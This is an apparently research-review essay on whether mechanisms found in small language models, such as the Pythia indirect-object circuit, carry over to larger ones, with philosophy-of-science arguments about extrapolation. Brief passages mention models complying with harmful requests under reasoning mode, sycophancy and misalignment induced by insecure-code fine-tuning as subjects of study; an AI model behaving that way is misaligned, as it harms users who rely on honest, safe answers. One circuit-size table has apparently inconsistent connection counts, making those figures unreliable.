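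Reasoning made the largest difference in the largest of these models, and the same was true on the paper's two other safety benchmarks. Lanham and colleagues' trend would suggest the opposite, but the tests are not equivalent. Turning reasoning on also switches the model into a mode with its own training, so the harmful responses may come from that training rather than from the written steps. Editing the steps and checking whether each model still complies would separate these two explanations.

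## Which mechanisms found in small models are also found in larger ones?

Some mechanisms found in small models do recur in larger ones, especially on simple language tasks. The most detailed evidence covers the Pythia family, whose models all trained on the same text. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters for four tasks:

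- completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" rather than "John" (the indirect-object task)
- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence
- ending "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32
- following "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is"

One study looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of each model's performance on each task, and repeated the search throughout training. Larger models had larger circuits, and the heads in a circuit often changed. But on the indirect-object task, which the study examined most closely, every model that learned the task used much the same algorithm.

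### The indirect-object task

One way to complete the sentence about John and Mary is to list the names, cross out the one that appears twice and say the other. Earlier researchers had found a circuit in GPT-2 small that works roughly like this. The Pythia version has three steps:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads register that "John" has appeared before.
2. S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject) use that information to signal which name to avoid and where it is.
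3. Name-mover heads use the signal to attend to "Mary" instead of "John", and copy "Mary" to the output. Copy-suppression heads make the repeated name less likely.

Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step contributed to the model's preference for "Mary". For the S-inhibition heads, the measure was

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of disabling the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers}}{\text{effect of disabling all earlier heads' input to the name movers}}.$$

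A share near 100 per cent means nearly everything the name movers need from earlier heads comes through the S-inhibition heads. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads. They stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task.

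The match between model sizes is close but imperfect. Pythia-160M's circuit lacks the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models' circuits. A share of 50 per cent also means that other processes could contribute.

Individual heads are much less stable than the algorithm. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped being one after about 30 billion, yet the model could still do the task. If a job can move between heads within one model, we should expect relocation across model sizes, meaning that heads in different places do the same job.

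Name-mover heads also appeared at similar points in training, after 2 to 8 billion tokens at every size that Tigges and colleagues traced. Larger models did not always learn faster. On the indirect-object task, the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned about as fast as Pythia-160M.

Circuits may grow simply because larger models have more parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) searched for the circuits that five Pythia models use to repeat a word from earlier in a random sequence. The last column below is the product of the two columns before it.

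| Model | Connections in the model | Share in the circuit (%) | Connections in the circuit (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 32.9 | 440 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 12.2 | 1,400 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 4.3 | 3,500 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 9.4 | 940 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2.6 | 2,100 |

Pythia-1B has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-410M but fewer layers and heads, and its circuit is less than a third the size. These circuit sizes are rough because the search did not use the same cut-off for every model, but they suggest that circuit size depends more on the number of layers and heads than on the number of parameters.

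### Training data and shared features

Small and large models also tend to respond alike to changes in their training data. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of 40 to 760 million parameters on ten different datasets and measured their loss on six tests. Datasets that gave a small model a lower loss usually did the same for the largest model. The largest model's losses were generally highly correlated with those of a 57-million-parameter model trained with 175 times less compute. Across the small models, the correlation was consistently high on four tests but weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering benchmarks.

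A small model can be informative even about a task it can't do. On two benchmarks, small models scored no better than chance, but changes in their loss still tracked those in the largest model. This is useful to developers who want to compare datasets with little compute.

However, these results concern predictions, and models with different mechanisms could produce the same results. Training on encyclopedia articles should help almost any model predict encyclopedia text, whatever mechanism it uses. The largest model is also small by current standards. Grosse and colleagues found the shift from phrases to themes by comparing models that were all larger than these.

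Anthropic's 2025 article *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* describes a mechanism found in a smaller model that is more common in a larger one. Some features represent a concept, such as smallness, regardless of the language of the prompt. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Someone who studied only the smaller model would have found shared features but underestimated how common they are in the larger one. Two models are too few to show how the proportion changes with size.

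### Tasks that small models can already do

The choice of tasks limits the evidence for continuity. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks simple enough for small models, and every model except the smallest finished training with about the same score. A larger model seems most likely to have a new mechanism when it can do something that a smaller one can't, but then there is no small-model mechanism to compare it with. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, might give different results. Their detailed test of the algorithm covers only the indirect-object task. For the pronoun and agreement tasks, they mainly checked that neuron blocks did most of the computation, as in other models.

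An older study, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), illustrates the problem. It investigated how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. With four options, Chinchilla chose the right letter 68 per cent of the time, while the 7- and 1-billion-parameter versions were at chance. The 7-billion-parameter version did slightly better, at 32 per cent, when scored on the text of the answers, so it evidently knew some of them but couldn't match them to their letters.

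In the largest model, 45 of the 5,200 attention heads and neuron blocks provided 80 per cent of the direct support for the right letter. The most interesting were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter beside the right answer and copy it. This was early evidence that researchers could use methods developed on small models to study a large one. Because the smaller models couldn't do the task, the result didn't show that a small model's mechanism had carried over.

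A researcher familiar with small models might have wrongly guessed, by analogy with induction heads, that the model attaches each letter to the text of its answer, attends to the right text and then retrieves the letter. Lieberum and colleagues found that the heads attend to the letters themselves, which rules this out. Their own explanation was incomplete, because their simplified version of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters.

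### Transferring a circuit to a larger model

If small and large models share mechanisms, a small model's circuit should help researchers find the corresponding circuit in a larger one. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tested this on six tasks. They gave each head and neuron block in the small model a score for its importance to a task, and used a matrix $W$ to predict the scores in the large model:

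$$\hat{s}_{\text{large}} = s_{\text{small}}\,W.$$

To learn $W$, they ran the large model with its high-scoring parts intact and its low-scoring parts disrupted. They adjusted $W$ until the outputs resembled those of the undisrupted model, with a penalty for keeping too many parts. In the most demanding version, they learned $W$ from five tasks and applied it to the sixth.

Shao and colleagues scored each predicted circuit by how much performance it preserved, averaged over circuits of different sizes. An untrained matrix scored about 0.25. For Llama-3 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, the circuits predicted for unseen tasks averaged 0.44, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model. The small model's scores contributed to this result, since scrambling them lowered the score on multiple-choice questions from 0.48 to 0.27.

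Transfer seems to weaken over larger gaps. The table gives the best multiple-choice results for each pair of models. The last column is a recalculation that counts only the improvement over an untrained matrix.

| Small and large model | Transferred circuit | Circuit found directly | Reported recovery (%) | Recovery above baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103 | 105 |
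| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50 | 34 |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29 | 6 |

Recovery halves between the first and second rows because the direct method works about twice as well on the 8-billion-parameter model, while the transferred circuit's score hardly changes. The 103 per cent in the first row may therefore reflect a poor direct circuit more than an excellent transfer. Very little transferred in the Qwen2.5 models, even between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, so model family matters at least as much as the gap in size.

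The indirect-object results are more surprising because researchers first found that circuit in the GPT-2 family. Circuits found directly in the medium and large GPT-2 models scored 1.42 and 1.30, while those transferred from a smaller GPT-2 model scored between 0.22 and 0.30, about the same as an untrained matrix.

That failure doesn't prove that the larger GPT-2 models use a different algorithm. An importance score doesn't describe what a part does, so the mapping could fail even if the algorithm were the same. For the same reason, a successful transfer shows only that a small model can help locate the important parts of a larger one, and those parts might perform different steps from the ones in the small model.

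### Attention design and model family

The design of a model's attention layers may shape its circuits more than its size does. Pythia uses multi-head attention, in which every head has its own keys (used to choose which positions to attend to) and values (the information the head retrieves from those positions). Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values.

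*Architecture, Not Scale* compares the two families by counting how many heads must be disabled, starting with the most important, to cause 80 per cent damage to performance on a task. Every model in the family could answer the factual questions in the table.

| Model | Indirect object | Repeated random tokens | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
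| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 (or 8) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Within each family, the counts show no consistent trend with size across the three tasks. Between families, the Qwen2.5 circuits look far more concentrated. The paper attributes this to grouped-query attention, but acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method. Isolating the effect of attention design would require training models that differ only in that design.

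Some of the contrast may come from how heads were counted. Disabling one shared set of keys and values affects six or seven heads in these Qwen2.5 models. If each ablation disabled a shared set, a count of 1 on the indirect-object task would represent six or seven heads, more than any of the Pythia counts, but the large difference on facts would remain.

Another reason for caution is that in the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for both names and facts is in layer 0, the first layer. Every later layer depends on its output, so disabling it may damage the model generally. The paper's control ablations were in other layers, so they can't rule this out.

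*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) shows that early-layer ablations can be misleading. In OLMo 1B, disabling five heads chosen for a sequence-completion task, mostly in the first layer, lowered accuracy by 81 percentage points. Disabling random heads from the same layers lowered it by an average of 57.5 points.

*Architecture, Not Scale* also reports an abrupt change in factual recall between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but its figures for the smaller model conflict. One passage gives eight ablations, while the results table gives one, the same as for the larger models. The most important head's move from layer 4 to layer 0 is better evidence of a change, though the same mechanism could still have moved to a different layer.

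Xu's main comparison holds size roughly constant. It covers Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token. On the indirect-object task, a different group of heads mattered most in each:

- In Pythia, disabling previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 82 points.
- In OLMo, disabling S-inhibition heads lowered it by 32 points.
- In OLMoE, disabling name-mover heads lowered it by 18 points.

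Disabling the name movers in Pythia raised accuracy by 7 points. This seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, but Xu chose heads by where they attend, while Tigges and colleagues also required that disabling a head make the right name less likely relative to the wrong one. When Xu disabled Pythia's name movers and S-inhibition heads together, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. This fits the three-step algorithm, so the models might share it but have different backups, though Xu's tests don't show whether they do.

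In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) tested six models of different sizes and families on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" All were at least 98 per cent accurate. In four Qwen models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, one or two attention heads in a middle or late layer seemed to produce a signal for "greater than", which later layers used. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the signal was already present before the layer containing the most important head. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these two models spread the computation over many heads.

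The evidence for a similarity within the Qwen family is more convincing than the evidence for a difference between Qwen and Llama. Bhardia and colleagues looked for the signal in only the two directions along which a model's internal states varied most, so they could have missed an earlier signal in the Qwen models. Their head scores also don't clearly separate the families. Llama's top two heads scored 0.23 and 0.09, a sharper contrast than the 0.22 and 0.13 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

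### Several mechanisms for one task

A circuit may appear to carry over to a larger model because it combines several mechanisms. The usual method for finding circuits scores each connection on many examples and averages the scores, so it returns one circuit even if the model handles the examples in different ways.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrates this by mixing addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. The table shows how much of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's performance each circuit recovered, where 1 matches the whole model and 0 is no better than the disrupted baseline.

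| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on additions | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Additions only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each of the first two circuits fails on the other's task, but the mixed circuit works on both. Its scores do not show that it combines two mechanisms.

Even within a single task, a circuit that works on one variant may not work on another. The same study created variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in 7 neither did. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for finding the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that question but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth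 object.

An averaged circuit could therefore work well in both a small and a large model even if the balance of mechanisms inside it had changed, for example through the shift from induction heads towards function-vector heads.

Circuits can differ even when the underlying mechanism is the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for their copying task, using sets of words that ranged from fairly rare to very common. The circuits contained different connections, even when the search was repeated with equally common words. Yet connections found with one set of words generally helped with the others too. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most of the word sets recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

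To check that their method could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. They confirmed by ablation that six of these networks used different parts for the two rules. The method correctly found that these circuits differed in function as well as structure.

Some of the turnover that Tigges and colleagues saw in their circuits may therefore come from the search method, but not all of it can, because they also measured changes in what particular heads did. Researchers can test whether two circuits in the same model are equivalent by running each on the other's examples. There is no equally direct test for circuits in models of different sizes, because those models have no connections in common.

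### Where continuity has been observed

Small and large models share mechanisms most clearly when they are base models of the same family, trained on the same data, and doing short tasks that both can do well. On the indirect-object task, the shared mechanism is found in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, a factor of about 18. This also depends on describing the mechanism by what groups of attention heads do, because the individual heads change even within one model.

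Tigges and colleagues did not study post-training, so their results don't show whether a circuit in a small base model would still be present in a large assistant. Their results also don't cover abilities that appear only in larger models.

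## How much can understanding a small model tell us about a larger one?

Some circuits found in small models also appear in larger ones, such as the circuit for identifying indirect objects in the Pythia family. Other mechanisms become less important with scale. Few-shot learning in larger models, for example, depends less on induction heads and more on function-vector heads. Researchers who use a small model as a testbed need to know which case applies, ideally before analyzing the larger model. Philosophers of biology and economics have argued about a version of this problem since the 1990s.

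### Why matching outputs are not enough

Suppose a testbed and its target give harmful answers equally often on 500 prompts. The rates could match on those prompts by chance, or because researchers adjusted the testbed's training data until they did. In either case, the match would give no reason to expect the rates to agree on other prompts. Fine-tuned models with identical overall rates of misalignment also often differ on particular kinds of misbehaviour.

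Knowing how a small model produces its answers helps researchers predict when a larger model should behave the same way and when it should not. For example, a small model that answers by copying the nearest example should fail when that example is misleading, and a larger model that also copies should fail on the same prompts.

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, makes a similar argument about scientific models in general, distinguishing success on one occasion from reliability in a type of use. For example, forecasters may use a simulation to predict whether a hurricane will push the sea above a dangerous level. One correct forecast could be luck, but if nearly all its forecasts are correct, the simulation probably has some property that helps, such as representing the processes behind the surge accurately enough. Parker also warns against concluding that a model is good in general because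 it fits past observations. Scientists usually know that some of a model's assumptions are false, and a false assumption that was harmless in one prediction may cause errors in another.

### The extrapolator's circle

A small model's mechanism can justify confidence in predictions about a larger model only if the larger model shares that mechanism. In a problem known as the extrapolator's circle, researchers seem to need to understand the larger model's mechanism before they can tell whether it is shared. But if they understood it, they could make predictions from it directly, without the small model.

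Suppose X causes Y in one population by way of Z, and we want to know whether X also causes Y in a second population. We might check whether X causes Z and Z causes Y in the second population, but those checks would answer the question by themselves, so we would have learned nothing extra from the first. In a study of sycophancy, X could be the user's opinion, Z the attention heads that carry it forward, and Y the model's answer. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, credits this problem to LaFollette and Shanks, who wrote about animal experiments, and to the philosopher Daniel Steel's 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*.

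One alternative is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a known reason to doubt it. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that this rule makes extrapolation easiest to justify where we know least. Outsiders can't look inside a company's newest closed model, so they know of few internal differences between it and a small open one. By this rule, they could extrapolate to it more freely than to a model they had studied.

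*Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal research, adds that an account of extrapolation has to explain how extrapolation can succeed even when the model and the target differ in ways that matter.

### Comparing only the stages that matter

Steel's answer to both problems is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the model organism, then compare it with the target only at the stages where a difference is likely and would change the conclusion. If every influence on the outcome has to pass through one late stage, they may need to compare only that stage.

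Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by mould. It caused cancer in rats, but researchers had not found the same effect in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. A trial that deliberately exposed people would have been unethical, so researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first step was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rats, the poison bound to DNA and led to a particular mutation, which also appeared in human cells in the laboratory. The researchers concluded that rats were the better guide to humans, although they had not traced every step from exposure to tumour in people.

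Researchers can make a similar comparison for the indirect-object circuit without tracing every connection in a new model. They can start by checking whether the name-mover heads still get most of their information through the S-inhibition heads, since a change there would alter the algorithm.

However, transformers rarely have a convenient late stage that everything must pass through, because information in the running total can bypass any single head. Everything that affects the next token does come together in the final running total, but by then the answer is nearly complete, so comparing two models there is not much better than comparing their outputs.

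Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, explains what Steel's method would establish if it worked. Suppose a substance promotes cancer in rats, and none of the pathways through which it acts counteracts another. If the same mechanism is intact in at least some people, we can infer that the substance promotes cancer in humans. This inference gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Russo objects that it also doesn't identify the human mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities.

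Language models can violate the condition about opposing influences, since some Pythia heads support the right answer while others suppress it. A modest change in the balance between such influences can reverse the overall effect, so Steel's inference is least secure in cases of reweighting.

### What medicine suggests

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, doubt that mechanisms can usually justify extrapolation. One of their examples is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats, which were believed to reduce extra beats and were therefore expected to reduce sudden deaths. In a trial of 1,827 people who had survived a heart attack, 4.5 per cent of those taking either of two such drugs died of irregular heartbeats or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2 per cent of those taking a placebo. The drugs had activated an unsuspected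 harmful mechanism. Howick and colleagues argue that Steel's method has the same weakness, because researchers may choose the wrong stage to compare or miss a mechanism that bypasses that stage.

A mechanism found in the laboratory can also fail to have the expected effect elsewhere. In laboratory tests, St John's wort increases the activity of enzymes that break down many drugs, including steroids. Yet a clinical study suggested that it did not lower patients' levels of certain steroids, presumably because something in the body compensated. Backup heads could similarly compensate in a large language model, hiding a mechanism that the large model shares with a small one.

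Howick and colleagues also argue that comparative process tracing never escapes the circle. In the aflatoxin case, the evidence of similarity came partly from studies of humans and human cells, which they say made the rat studies redundant. I think this objection goes too far. The cell studies showed that the poison damaged human DNA, but not that the damage led to tumours in people. The rat studies supplied evidence for that link, so the conclusion depended on both kinds of study.

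Khosrowi's more precise requirement is that information about the target be partial, meaning that it would not reveal the effect by itself. A test that distinguishes between two mechanisms researchers have already studied in small models can meet this requirement on a closed model. The model's outputs don't show what each attention head does, but they can favour one mechanism over the other.

Howick and colleagues accept that mechanisms sometimes help. Aspirin benefits people whose stroke came from a blocked artery but may harm those whose stroke came from a burst one, and doctors can tell the two apart with a scan. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail elderly people often have reduced liver function, so doctors could have suspected the danger. In both cases, knowing the mechanism helps show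 where a result should not be applied. Small-model explanations can be useful in the same way. If a larger model is known to differ at an important stage, researchers have a reason not to extrapolate, even if they can't predict what it will do instead.

### Adequate for which purpose?

Whether a small model is good enough depends on what researchers want to use it for. Parker argues that a model's adequacy for a purpose also depends on the target being modeled, the user, the method and the circumstances. For example, a developer who can disable attention heads in the large model may need less from the small one than an outsider who can only send prompts to the large model.

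A small model can suggest useful hypotheses about a larger one even when its mechanism doesn't carry over, because researchers will test the hypotheses in the larger model anyway. Predicting the direction of a change requires the two models to be more similar, and choosing which attention heads to disable requires them to be more similar still. Showing that a large model will never behave in some way is even harder, because studying the small model can't rule out other mechanisms in the large one that might produce the behaviour.

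Trott suggests five ways in which two circuits can correspond, and these help make such purposes more specific. The last column below gives one practical use for each.

| Respect | What the two models share | What it could help with |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Parts that do the same job | Predicting what happens when that job is disrupted |
| Developmental | Parts that form at a similar point in training | Deciding when to check a new model |
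| Positional | Parts in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth | Deciding where to look |
| Relational | Parts that connect to others in the same way | Finding the rest of the circuit |
| Configurational | Similar regions or patterns in the space of weights or internal states | Adapting a tool that reads or edits them |

Trott treats the functional respect as the minimum, and in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* suggests checking it by disabling the circuit in each model and seeing whether their behaviour changes in similar ways.

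Trott then measured two of the other respects, timing and position, for heads that attend to the previous token. The test covered Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, nine training runs of each with different random seeds, and 16 checkpoints per run. Each head's score was the average share of attention that a token gave to the one before it:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,i-1).$$

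Here $n$ is the number of tokens in a sentence and $A_h(i,i-1)$ is head $h$'s attention from token $i$ to the previous token.

The heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, at all four model sizes. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95 per cent of the variation in each model's highest score. The heads' position varied more, even between runs of the same size. In the 14-million-parameter model, for instance, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

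Trott chose a simple mechanism and closely related models, reasoning that findings should generalise at least under these conditions. The test did not disable any heads, so matching timing doesn't establish that they did the same job across models, which most safety uses would need. The largest model tested is also tiny by current standards.

### The same effect in the proxy and the target

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat the problem as one of cause and effect. They call everything a developer controls in training, including the architecture and data, a training recipe $\psi$. The effect of a change $a$ on an outcome $y$ is

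$$\tau(a,y;\psi)=\mathbb{E}[y(a)\mid\psi]-\mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing)\mid\psi].$$

The first term is the average outcome with the change and the second is the average without it. If $\psi'$ is the recipe for a smaller proxy model, the proxy is valid for this question only if

$$\tau(a,y;\psi)=\tau(a,y;\psi').$$

Suppose that adding mathematical texts to the training data raises a small model's reasoning score from 40 to 46 and a large one's from 70 to 76. The effect is 6 points in both models, so the condition holds despite their different scores. If the large model's score rises only to 71, the condition fails, even though both models improved. The effect can also change direction. The same fine-tuning made larger Flan-PaLM models better at rejecting false sums but made the smallest one worse.

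When small models serve as testbeds for large ones, experiments on the small models alone cannot establish that an effect is the same in both. Training a hundred small models instead of ten gives a more precise estimate of the effect in small models, but leaves the effect in large ones unknown. Testing whether the two are equal requires further experiments at a larger scale.

A proxy can still be useful if the effect changes predictably with scale, as the best learning rate does. König and colleagues describe a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousand times less compute. But these predictions work best for pretraining loss and can fail when the mix of training data changes. König and colleagues therefore treat a "scaling law" as a claim about larger models that needs its own evidence.

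Comparing the size of an effect in two models can't establish whether they share a mechanism, because different mechanisms can respond to a change by the same amount, and the same mechanism can be stronger in the larger model. Khosrowi distinguishes between differences in the conditions, in how strongly those conditions act, and in the structure of the mechanism. As an example of a structural difference, extra lessons might help pupils in one place but lower their results in another, where other pupils look down on anyone who needs extra lessons. Correcting for the number of lessons would not fix a prediction that assumes the lessons help. A curve fitted to small models can fail in the same way if the structure changes above the largest size tested, as the U-shaped results illustrate.

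A testbed may also use a different kind of training from the one researchers want to understand. Privacy researchers often fine-tune a model repeatedly on some data to estimate how much of it would leak after pretraining, where a model may see each text only once. According to König and colleagues, this tends to overestimate the risk. Researchers make a similar substitution when they fine-tune a small model on insecure code to learn about misalignment that might arise in ordinary training. Even if fine-tuning had the same effect on models of every size, ordinary training could have a different effect.

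### How much evidence does a test provide?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much more a discriminating test can reveal than matching outputs. Suppose the probability that a large model shares the small model's mechanism is $p$ before a test. If the mechanism is the same, the large model passes with probability $s$. If it is different, it passes with probability $d$. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a pass is

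$$P(\text{same}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)d}.$$

Each row below starts from 60 per cent.

| Test | Passes if the same | Passes if different | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outputs match | 95% | 70% | 67% | 20% |
| Strong discriminating test | 90% | 10% | 93% | 14% |
| Weak discriminating test | 90% | 50% | 73% | 23% |

Matching outputs raise the probability of a shared mechanism by only 7 points, because the outputs would probably have matched even without one. Mismatched outputs lower it by 40 points, so ordinary comparisons of outputs are better at ruling out a shared mechanism than at confirming one.

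Seven output matches would provide nearly as much evidence as one pass on the strong discriminating test if they were independent, but they usually aren't. If a different mechanism gives the same answers on familiar prompts, it will probably do so on the next one too, so that match adds very little evidence.

The last row shows why unconsidered mechanisms matter. If the alternatives as a whole would pass half the time, a pass raises the probability to only 73 per cent.

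Researchers can estimate these passing rates by training small networks, confirming by ablation which mechanism each uses, and counting how many of each kind pass the test. Because their mechanisms are known, the small networks also help researchers interpret the large model's outputs. The estimates are still uncertain, since the passing rates may change with size.

Confidence that the two models share a mechanism is also different from confidence in a prediction about the larger one. Suppose a prediction is right 90 per cent of the time if the mechanism is the same and 30 per cent of the time if it is not. If there is a 67 per cent chance that the mechanism is the same, the prediction has about a 70 per cent chance of being right. If that chance is 93 per cent, the prediction has about an 86 per cent chance of being right.

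### What a careful researcher would do

The claim that large models learn from examples through function-vector heads is too vague to test. A testable version would be that, in base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, disabling the top function-vector heads lowers few-shot accuracy more than disabling the same number of induction heads. This specifies the range of models, the purpose (predicting the effect of disabling heads), and the measure. The measure matters because the two kinds of head ranked the other way round on another measure of in-context learning.

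The researcher should also decide in advance which result would lead them to withdraw the claim. Here, that result could be a 70-billion-parameter base model in which induction heads mattered at least as much, even after excluding heads that do both jobs. Otherwise, it is easy to redefine the claim when a result doesn't fit, as the flipped-label study did by calling the largest GPT-3 model small.

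The next step is to repeat the ablation at several sizes. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, removing either kind of head had a similar effect, so someone who studied only that model would have missed the difference. Several training runs at each size would also help, where researchers can afford them. If 40 per cent of runs learn a mechanism, a researcher who examines one run has a 60 per cent chance of missing it, but one who examines five independent runs has only about an 8 per cent chance.

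The models should share their training data and procedure as far as possible. König and colleagues warn that researchers who compare public models can mistake one cause for another. Newer models often have both improved architectures and training data better suited to benchmarks, so a gain that seems to come from the architecture may come from the data.

Post-training needs its own comparison, with a base and a post-trained model at each size. Here are some invented rates of sycophancy:

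| Model size | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 50% |
| Large | 30% | 35% |

Among base models, the larger model is 10 points more sycophantic than the smaller one, but among post-trained models it is 15 points less sycophantic. Comparing only the small base model with the large post-trained one would hide this reversal and suggest that size raises sycophancy by 15 points. The 56-model study of factual sycophancy found a similar reversal in how far models shifted under pressure.

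Researchers should then run the discriminating test on the largest available model, which is likely to be the closest in scale to the target. If they have access to the model's internals, they can disable the parts at the stage where the mechanism seems most likely to differ. Otherwise, they have to rely on prompts. Both methods are worth using where possible, and König and colleagues similarly recommend combining research strategies with different weaknesses.

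If a developer changes a model because of the results, the tests need repeating, because training a model to stop a behaviour could change the mechanism that the researchers had understood. Steel's book includes a similar case, in which an irrigation project let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year. As Trott recounts, the project at first helped both landowners and labourers. But the landowners now had to harvest quickly before planting again, so they began renting machines instead of hiring workers, and labourers earned less.

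### When the target does not exist yet

Researchers can't run these tests on a model that nobody has trained. Khosrowi distinguishes explaining an effect that has already appeared from predicting the effect of a change nobody has made yet. The aflatoxin research concerned an effect that had already appeared, since some people had already been exposed and developed cancer. Giving out insecticide-treated bed nets in a region that has never had them calls for a prediction. Existing infection data can't show whether people will hang the nets over their beds or use them for fishing. Researchers can at least test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask people how they would use the nets.

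Researchers cannot test the parts of a future language model in this way, so they have to assume how far the patterns in existing models will continue. Suppose that, after a discriminating test, there is a 93 per cent chance that the largest available model shares a mechanism with the small one. If it does, suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the mechanism will persist through the next increase in scale. The chance that both are true is about 74 per cent. The test supports only the 93 per cent figure. To estimate the other, researchers would need a record of how often mechanisms had persisted through similar increases in the past.

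Even such a record might not cover new abilities. As König and colleagues point out, researchers can't study an emergent behaviour in proxies too small to show it. A future model might also have a second mechanism for a familiar behaviour, so that disabling the first no longer prevents the behaviour. If the developer changes the architecture, data or post-training as well as the size, evidence from past increases in size alone becomes a weaker guide to the new model.

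The developer can start testing during training by running a prepared discriminating test on each checkpoint, but an early checkpoint is only a proxy for the finished model. A model's parts can change roles during training, as when a head in Pythia-160M stopped being a name mover. The developer would therefore need to test the finished base model too, and test it again after post-training. Howick and colleagues suggest introducing medical treatments slowly when their mechanisms are poorly understood, and making changes in response to what doctors observe. A developer could similarly release a new model to a limited group of users first and compare its behaviour with predictions written down in advance.
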